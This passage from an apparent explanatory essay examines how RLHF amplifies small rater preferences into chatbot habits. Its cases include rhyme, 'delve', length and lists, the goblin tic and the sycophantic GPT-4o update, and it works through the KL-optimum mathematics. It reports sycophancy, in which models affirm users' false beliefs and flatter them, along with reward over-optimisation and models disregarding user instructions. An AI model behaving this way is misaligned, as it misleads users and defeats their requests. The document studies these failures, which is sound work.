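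The five features did not include rhyme. The same method could test it, although removing a poem's rhymes would also change many of its words. Without such a test, all three explanations remain possible. One is that the reward model wrongly treated rhyme as a sign of some other quality, in which case raters may not have cared about rhyme, just as they may not have cared about jargon.

### A preference for familiar text

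Branwen's hypothesis about poetry resembles a broader idea from psychology. People tend to like things they have encountered often, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better written. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative, a tendency they call typicality bias.

Measuring it requires a number for how familiar a text is. The researchers used the probability that a base model assigns to the text, since a base model has learned to predict an enormous sample of human writing. They then wrote the reward as

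$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the base model's probability for the answer, and ε is noise. The weight α measures the bias toward familiar answers. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public data set in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability, token by token, also tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

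The Bradley–Terry formula converts these numbers into win rates. Suppose two answers are equally correct, but the base model assigns the tokens of one, on average, about 1.2 times the probability of the other's. With α at 0.57, the reward gap is 0.57 × ln 1.2, or about 0.10, and the more familiar answer wins about 52.6% of the time. If its tokens are 2.7 times as probable, it wins about 64% of the time. Small differences in familiarity would rarely decide a single comparison, but they could matter a great deal over thousands of them.

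It is less certain how much of this is bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may well assign the clearer one a higher probability. The estimate of α would then include some real differences in quality that matching the pairs on correctness does not remove.

The measurement also doesn't match the formula. The formula uses the log-probability of the entire answer, which falls as the answer gets longer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, which avoids penalising an answer simply for being long. An α of 0.57 per token is not equivalent to 0.57 for the whole answer, so it cannot be used directly to calculate how far training will shift the chat model.

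For poetry, typicality bias would favour rhyme only if the base model assigned rhymed poems a higher probability given the user's prompt. That is plausible when the prompt simply asks for a poem, because the web is full of amateur verse, but less so when it names Whitman or asks for free verse. Heuser's base model seldom rhymed when continuing postwar poems, so rhyme was atypical in that setting. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate α separately for poems, so their analysis of HelpSteer's ratings cannot settle the question.

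If raters do share a taste for the familiar, collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not remove it from the reward model, because more data makes the model reproduce raters' preferences more accurately, including the tastes they share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes in its discussion of earlier work that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias.

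### "Delve" and the raters' English

Chatbots also overuse certain words, most famously "delve," and familiarity doesn't easily explain this habit. Several of these words are fairly rare in ordinary writing, so a simple preference for familiar text should have made them even rarer in chatbots' writing.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the stage of training at which such words become common. They took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and cut each one in half. They then had the base and chat versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continue the first halves. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the chat model's. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. The chat model used 814 words significantly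 more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the real abstracts did.

The overuse therefore appeared after pre-training. This does not prove that preference training caused it, because Meta had also given the chat model instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider these unlikely to affect vocabulary so strongly, but the comparison cannot rule them out.

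The researchers then tested whether people prefer the overused words. The chat model wrote hundreds of versions of the same abstracts, and the researchers chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that had many of the overused words and one that had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. After removing careless participants, the researchers had 4,039 choices. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

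In a reward model, that preference would amount to a gap of about 0.10 points. It is also less certain than Juzek and Ward's significant result suggests, because their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them and all were about the same 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same estimate of 0.524, but its reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.016. On those figures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 55%, a range that includes 50%, or no preference.

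People chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have noticed the word and disliked it. Before the experiment, they had removed every abstract containing "delve" or any of 20 other words already notorious as signs of AI writing, because they were concerned that public mockery of such words would influence the answers. The experiment therefore supports a general link between raters' choices and overused vocabulary, but provides no direct evidence about "delve".

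Researchers have given the same explanation for other habits, with even less evidence. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' habit of denying one thing to assert another, a version of an old rhetorical figure in which speakers correct themselves for emphasis. It says human feedback is probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that this is an inference from work on single words. Its measurements compare people with chat models and include no base model, so they cannot show when in training the habit arose.

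A popular explanation for chatbots' overuse of "delve" is the raters' regional English. AI companies hire many raters in Africa, where, according to this account, the word is more common in formal writing than it is in Britain or the United States. The raters would then have rewarded prose that sounded normal to them but odd to users elsewhere. If so, the raters were clearly an unrepresentative sample of users.

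There is little evidence that chatbots picked up words like "delve" from raters who speak African English. Juzek and Ward describe the idea as speculation that follow-up work has not substantiated. Their own experiment cannot test it because all the participants came from the Global South, so any preference they showed could be regional or shared by readers everywhere. A proper test would give the same pairs of texts, including some with "delve", to people in, for example, Nigeria and Britain and compare their choices. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT mostly lived in the United States and Southeast Asia, so African English is not an obvious source of that model's vocabulary.

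Other explanations fit what is known at least as well. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, so the habit may be ordinary language change moving faster than usual. The task itself could also be responsible, because people skimming an unfamiliar scientific abstract may take certain words as a sign of quality, whatever dialect they speak. This is close to Branwen's account of rhyme, in which raters also cannot easily judge the substance and rely on a surface feature instead.

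A taste for familiar text could coexist with a taste for unusual words, because a passage may be predictable overall and still contain a few words that sound scholarly. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, found this combination when GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrote 496 news articles. On average, words in the rewrites were more predictable from context than those in the originals, but they were also longer and less common.

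### Habits that make text harder to read

Recent evidence suggests that chatbots often write prose that is not easy to read, even though it should be if raters reward whatever is easy to take in. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examines constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or more difficult reading, such as long strings of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator") and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). It draws on conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6.

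Researchers compared nine models with roughly similar human writing, using film subtitles for conversation, posts from a question-and-answer site for coding, and school essays. All nine used more unusual word pairs than people did, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally describe people or animals. Most also used more stacked nouns in conversation.

The researchers also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back. The meaning stayed roughly the same, but most of the difficult constructions became rarer, which suggests that plainer wording had been available. Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording in any text, which would account for some of this drop. But text from the older Llama models changed much less, so translation alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

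How much this slows readers down is uncertain. Cekini and colleagues trained a model on eye-tracking data and used it to predict reading times for their 496 pairs of articles. It predicted 233.4 milliseconds per word for the AI rewrites and 229.9 for the originals. Because the rewrites were shorter, the predicted time for the whole article was slightly lower, at 115.6 seconds compared with 117.1. The per-word difference was consistent enough across the pairs to be statistically significant, but it is much smaller than the model's typical error on new passages, which was about 15 milliseconds per word.

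Clark and colleagues think that the difficult prose comes mostly from a different kind of training, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems. A correct answer earns the reward however badly it reads, and limits on length favour packing more into each sentence. Human raters, by contrast, have tended to reward longer answers. The Olmo models, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training, fit this explanation. The version trained to reason used rare word pairs about as heavily as the newest commercial models, while the base model and the ordinary chat model stayed close to the school essays.

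The researchers also tried to produce the effect themselves by training a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn structured data into English sentences and penalising it for length. It learned to choose the shorter of two grammatical wordings, for instance by leaving out an optional "that". This shows that pressure on length can change grammar in a small model. The same pressure may explain the prose of the largest models, but that is still a conjecture because nobody outside the companies can watch those models being trained.

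If Clark and colleagues are right, hard-to-read prose narrows the rater hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Readers' preferences could explain habits formed when human comparisons supplied most of the reward, as they did for InstructGPT, but would be a poor guide to habits formed later, in training that involved no reader. The rhyming habit belongs to the earlier period, since it was already well established in early 2023, when Sawicki and colleagues asked ChatGPT for poems in Whitman's style and it wrote quatrains.

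## How optimisation turns a slight preference into a fixed habit

If 60% of raters chose the rhymed poem, a chat model that copied their choices would still write plenty of free verse. But the models Heuser tested rhymed 95% of the time when the prompt left the form open. One explanation is that, at the optimum of the training objective, small differences in score become large differences in probability.

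### Solving the objective

The objective weighs average reward against the KL penalty. It does this separately for each prompt, so a derivation can take one prompt at a time and leave $x$ out of the notation. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps. The task is to choose a probability $\pi(y)$ for every answer so as to maximise

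$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. Lagrange's method handles the constraint by adding the term $\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\big)$ and setting the slope with respect to each probability to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Both β and λ are the same for every answer. Rearranging therefore gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

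$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each answer starts from its probability under the reference model and gains or loses according to its score. At β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.1 points more than another gains on it by a factor of 2.7. With a lead of 0.5 points, the factor is 148.

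No other set of probabilities scores as high on the objective as $\pi^*$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results.

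### A worked example with rhyme

Suppose that every poem either rhymes or does not, and that every rhymed poem scores $d$ points more than every unrhymed one. Adding up the formula over each group and dividing one total by the other removes $Z$ and leaves

$$\text{new odds of rhyme} = \text{old odds of rhyme} \times e^{d/\beta}$$

The odds here are the share of poems that rhyme divided by the share that do not.

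These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for ChatGPT. A 60% preference for rhyme gives a reward gap of 0.405. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds that a poem rhymes by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. If 70% of the reference model's poems rhyme, the odds start at 2.33 to 1 and rise to about 135 to 1, so 99.3% of the new model's poems rhyme.

The factor of 58 is the raters' odds, 1.5 to 1, raised to the tenth power. *RLVF* (2024) derives the same pattern in a related setting, where the optimum raises a preference ratio to the power 1/β. At β = 1, training multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds once, and any smaller β exaggerates the raters' preference.

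Now suppose the user forbids rhyme, and only 10% of the reference model's poems break that instruction. If the reward model still gives rhyme the same bonus of 0.405, reinforcement learning to the optimum raises that share to 86.5%.

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Share that rhymes, from 70% | Share that rhymes, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 77.8% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 84.0% | 20.0% |
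| 0.2 | 7.6 | 94.7% | 45.8% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 99.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.99% | 99.7% |

The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it is small for such a change. Going from 70% rhymed poems to 100% produces a divergence of ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, which gives a penalty of 0.036 points at β = 0.1. The extra rhyme adds about 0.12 points of reward. Even going from 10% to 100% adds 0.36 points of reward and a penalty of only 0.23. The penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, regardless of whether the poems still follow the user's request.

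### When the habit beats the instruction

A reward model that has learned to account for instructions will also lower the score of a poem that breaks one. Suppose a rhymed poem loses 0.5 points when the user has forbidden rhyme. Subtracting this from the 0.405 bonus for rhyme leaves a net gap of −0.095, and the share of rhymed poems falls from 10% to about 4%.

In general, if $b$ is the bonus for rhyme and $c$ the penalty for disobeying, training multiplies the odds of rhyme by $e^{(b-c)/\beta}$. The model therefore becomes more likely to rhyme against the user's wishes when $b$ exceeds $c$, and less likely when $c$ exceeds $b$.

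Whether the model ends up rhyming in most of its poems also depends on how often it rhymed before training. If it started at 10%, the bonus has to exceed the penalty by β ln 9, or about 0.22 points at β = 0.1, for more than half the poems to rhyme. With a bonus of 0.405, this happens when the penalty is below about 0.19. If the penalty is between 0.19 and 0.405, the model disobeys more often than it did before training, but in fewer than half its poems. As β shrinks, so does this range, and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the bonus or the penalty is larger.

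With optimisation this strong, a few comparisons can decide whether a chatbot obeys an instruction not to rhyme, because the penalty for disobeying has to come from the preference data. In the invented data set with only 20 comparisons where the prompt forbade rhyme, the crude reward model's bonus of 0.36 would, at β = 0.1, raise the share of forbidden rhymes from 10% to 81%. A reward model that had learned the exception would subtract about 2.2 points, and the share would fall below one in a billion.

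The condition could also explain why the same chatbot can follow a limit of two paragraphs but ignore a ban on rhyme. Requests about length are common, so a reward model has many chances to learn to give lower scores to responses that break them, but requests for unrhymed verse are probably rare.

### What the calculation leaves out

The value of β means little by itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different chat models. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the reward model reproduces the raters' odds exactly, though real reward models do so only roughly.

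Real training also stops short of the optimum. The formula assumes that training can set the probability of each answer to each prompt independently, but PPO adjusts one shared set of weights, in a limited number of steps, using a sample of the model's answers. According to Shapira and colleagues, PPO approximates the formula when it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

Heuser's measurements fit this picture only loosely. When prompts asked for unrhymed verse, 25% to 88% of the poems rhymed, depending on the model family. At a small β, the formula produces intermediate rates only if the bonus and the penalty nearly cancel. The measured rates could instead be averages over prompts with very different outcomes, as ChatGPT's success with blank verse and trouble with Whitman suggest. Training may also have ended well before the optimum.

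### A general result, tested on sycophancy

In the rhyme calculation, all poems of one kind had the same score. Shapira and colleagues drop that assumption and work out how optimisation affects any behaviour that is either present in an answer or absent. They study sycophancy, specifically agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies equally to rhyme.

Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that show the behaviour. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over those answers and $m_0$ the average over the rest. At the optimum, the share changes by

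$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The size of the change also depends on $p(1-p)$, which is zero if the reference model never shows the behaviour or always does. Optimisation therefore has little to amplify in a model that knows the right answer and almost never gives the wrong one, whatever the user believes.

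Stronger optimisation doesn't always strengthen a habit, because $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages of exponentials, which a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose all rhymed poems score 1, while 95% of unrhymed poems score 0 and the other 5% are superb and score 3. Rhymed poems score higher on average, and at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of rhyme by 1.4. But at β = 0.5 it multiplies them by 0.35, because stronger optimisation gives more weight to the few superb unrhymed poems. When optimisation is weak (β is large), only the two average scores matter.

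Shapira and colleagues then trace those average scores back to the raters. They pair every answer that agrees with the user's false belief with every answer that corrects it, and calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model fits the raters perfectly, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the conclusion still holds as long as that average is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

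Weak optimisation can make a habit less common even when answers that show it win most comparisons. Imagine that 95% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the other 5% are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 57% of comparisons overall, but the rare bad answers lower their average log-odds of winning to about −0.08. Weak optimisation would therefore make this model slightly less sycophantic.

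Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreeing with the user gets a higher score than giving the facts. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken hint from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the facts, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

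On most prompts, then, the scores favoured the correction. The researchers used this split to test the theory's prediction that optimisation should push behaviour in opposite directions on the two groups of prompts. They used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation, with no training involved. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where scores favoured agreement and fell on the others. Separately, a public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from.

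The best-of-N result is a convincing check on the mechanism, but not an independent one, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It does show that gaps measured on one model's answers predicted the drift in another's. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because the researchers produced the two sets of answers with different hidden instructions, one to support the user and one to be accurate. They acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging or confident style. The comparison with the PPO model involves a single pair.

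### How answers grew longer

Answer length is the best-documented case of a small skew in preference data growing during training. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons between answers. In WebGPT, people judged long answers to questions. In Stack, votes on a technical forum determined which answer was preferred. In RLCD, a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse answers.

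| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from sorting answers into groups of similar length and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the reward barely rose within groups, so nearly all of the improvement in score came from longer answers. The 2% figure is less reliable because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as large, the figure was 15%.

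Much of the exaggeration happened before PPO began. In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs and high confidence mainly where length predicted the preferred answer. When they rebalanced the WebGPT data so that long and short answers were preferred equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, so it had apparently learned little apart from length.

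The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated judges, which were language models imitating human raters, preferred the resulting model's answers on WebGPT to those of the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the learned reward model was used. The judges may also have favoured longer answers, but they did not choose on length alone, since they chose the longest of eight SFT answers only 48% of the time.

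Tripling β from 0.04 to 0.12 should have kept answers shorter, and clearly did so only on WebGPT, where the average length after training was 120 tokens instead of 230. On Stack the average hardly moved, from 257 to 250, and on RLCD it rose from 94 to 97. The Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, which may have obscured the effect, but the RLCD result shows that a heavier penalty does not reliably restrain a habit.

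Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that other features also grow. When they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, its summaries doubled in length, although the summaries raters had preferred were only slightly longer than those they had rejected. The summaries also copied much more from the posts, although the data contained only a slight preference for copying.

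Lists became more common even without a visible preference for them. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers used a list format. After RLHF, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers did. This happened with three of the five reward models tested, and also with the five models' average score, so it was probably not just a random quirk of one reward model.

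Under the odds formula, a slight preference could be enough to raise the rate of lists from 8% to 50%. That change multiplies the odds by 11.5, which at β = 0.1 requires a reward gap of 0.24, equivalent to preferring the list in 56% of comparisons. As with jargon, the reward models may have learned this bonus from something that often accompanies lists. A developer who checked the data for a preference for lists would have found nothing to worry about.

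These experiments used models that are small by current standards, but the skew in the data is widespread. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 commonly used preference data sets and found that the preferred answers were generally longer. Researchers were still designing corrections a year later. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposed one that drops the usual assumption of a straight-line relation between length and reward. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested in 2025 still favoured padded answers.

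### When the score and the quality part ways

A model can also keep gaining reward while its answers get worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. Scores reflect both real quality and error, so searching for the highest scores finds answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Overrating is especially likely when answers are very different from the text the reward model learned from.

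Measuring the effect requires knowing the true quality of every answer, which is impractical with human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised chat models against the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, but beyond a certain point it fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

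A KL penalty can stop a model from diverging too far. In these experiments, however, it allowed a higher score from the small reward model for a given divergence but gave no measurable gain in the gold score.

How far is too far depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true improvement that $M$ comparisons can support when the KL divergence is at most $K$. Roughly,

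$$\text{improvement} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the reference model brings no real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps only slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the limit by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. As in the earlier work, true quality was measured by a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, so the experiments cannot show how soon people themselves would start to rate the answers lower.

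Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar reversal with human preference data. They evaluated the trained models with a larger reward model and with a language model that was not trained on the preference data. In many runs, the larger reward model's scores fell even as the training objective improved, and the language model's judgments revealed more of this decline than the larger reward model's scores did. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way once the trained model moves far enough from the reference model.

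A limit on divergence that protects overall quality can still be loose enough to allow a rhyming habit. InstructGPT's data covered about 33,000 prompts, and the logarithm of 33,000 is 10.4. Aouad and colleagues' full formula also accounts for how many answers are relevant to a given prompt. Even if only one in a thousand were relevant, the limit would be about 3.5. Raising the share of rhymed poems from 70% to 99.3% produces a divergence of only 0.32, and raising it from 10% to 86.5% produces 1.6. Both figures apply only to prompts about poetry, so they would be far smaller when averaged over everything people ask a chatbot.

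When prompts leave the form open, a model can acquire the habit without over-optimisation. If 60% of readers prefer rhyme, a model that always rhymes satisfies more of them than one that rhymes 70% of the time, so its true average reward is higher. The other 40% almost never get the kind of poem they would have chosen. On prompts that forbid rhyme, the score and the user's satisfaction move in opposite directions. Because they are rare, a developer could see average quality improve throughout training while the model's compliance with these prompts fell sharply.

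## How a rewarded habit spreads to other contexts

The odds formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts that rewarding rhyme in birthday verses would change nothing else. A real chat model uses the same weights for every prompt, so such a reward can also change its answers to other requests. OpenAI traced one such case in 2026, after its models began to mention goblins.

### The goblin investigation

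According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear signs came in November 2025, just after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

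A rare word can nearly triple in frequency without most users noticing, and OpenAI did not find these numbers especially alarming. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, brought a larger increase. Gizmodo reported in *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* that some users now complained of goblins in "almost every conversation".

This time OpenAI looked at which users were getting responses that mentioned goblins. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

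The prompt alone could explain part of that difference, since a model told to be playful may mention goblins without any special training. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

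The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not measure the size of the advantage, which could have been small. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 points would, at the optimum, make a rare word about 2.7 times as common, close to the rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but ChatGPT also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model used creature words with and without the prompt during training. These words started out much less common without the prompt, but their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

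This parallel rise is the best evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training, but it is only a correlation. Some other reward might have favoured creature words in ordinary answers, which would also have made both rates rise together. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between the two explanations, but OpenAI did not report such a test.

OpenAI also did not explain why the reward favoured creatures, or whether its scores came from people or another model. The case is therefore evidence about how a reward can spread a habit, but not evidence that human raters liked goblins.

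### How GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. The developer reuses some of those answers as examples for SFT.
5. The model learns from the examples and becomes more likely to use the word.

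During reinforcement learning, the model uses the word "goblin" more often only if answers containing it earn higher scores. In the fourth step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate each example in full, including the word "goblin", regardless of why the developer kept that example. If the example appears in training without the Nerdy prompt, the model also learns to use the word without the prompt.

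OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were appropriate in context.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which had produced two thirds of the goblins in GPT-5.4's answers, and goblins became less common. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Users found it calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex to avoid the creatures.

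So the habit continued after the personality that had encouraged it was gone. It is less clear how much the recycled examples contributed to the habit in GPT-5.5, because part of its training may have happened while the faulty reward was still in use, and OpenAI did not separate the two effects.

A habit like this is unusually easy to find, because anyone can search for "goblin". The forum essay *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that the effects of rewards probably spread to other contexts far more often than such conspicuous cases suggest, through changes in formatting or framing that no search would reveal. It gives no data on how often this happens. Flattery, for example, is harder to count. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) explains that phrase counts measure surface language, while judging sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what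 the situation warranted.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

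OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for making the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer statement on 2 May said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. The update also included other changes, some meant to make better use of fresher data and of the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

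Changes to the reward mix that look safe separately can cause trouble together, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are flattering, and the combined reward scores a flattering answer 0.15 points lower than a frank one. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum reduces the share of flattering answers to 2.4%. If one change to the reward mix raises the relative score of flattering answers by 0.1 points, they still score 0.05 points lower than frank ones, and training reduces their share to 6.3%. If a second change of the same size is added, flattering answers score 0.05 points higher than frank ones, and training raises their share to 15.5%. A developer who tested either change alone would have seen training reduce flattery.

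OpenAI's two statements differ slightly on the role of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The first describes the data as something the company already used to teach its models, while the second presents the reward based on it as new to this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had used the data in another form before. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because he doubted anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

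OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

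The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because, like the training, it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their feedback makes the model more flattering, and the test then records the change as an improvement.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company trusted the favourable numbers over a few people's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

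The GPT-4o case is more relevant than the goblins to the hypothesis about raters' tastes, because at least one of the rewards came directly from people. But it is weaker evidence about how habits spread, because users pressed the buttons in all sorts of conversations, leaving no unrewarded setting for comparison. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish how much each change contributed.

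### Testing the spread in smaller models

Outside researchers have since tried to reproduce the goblin habit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught two small chat models four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins. For each habit, they trained 15 copies of each model, each under a different system prompt, for a total of 120 models. They then checked whether each copy kept its habit when the prompt changed. They trained the goblin models with SFT on answers that another language model had written to include the word.

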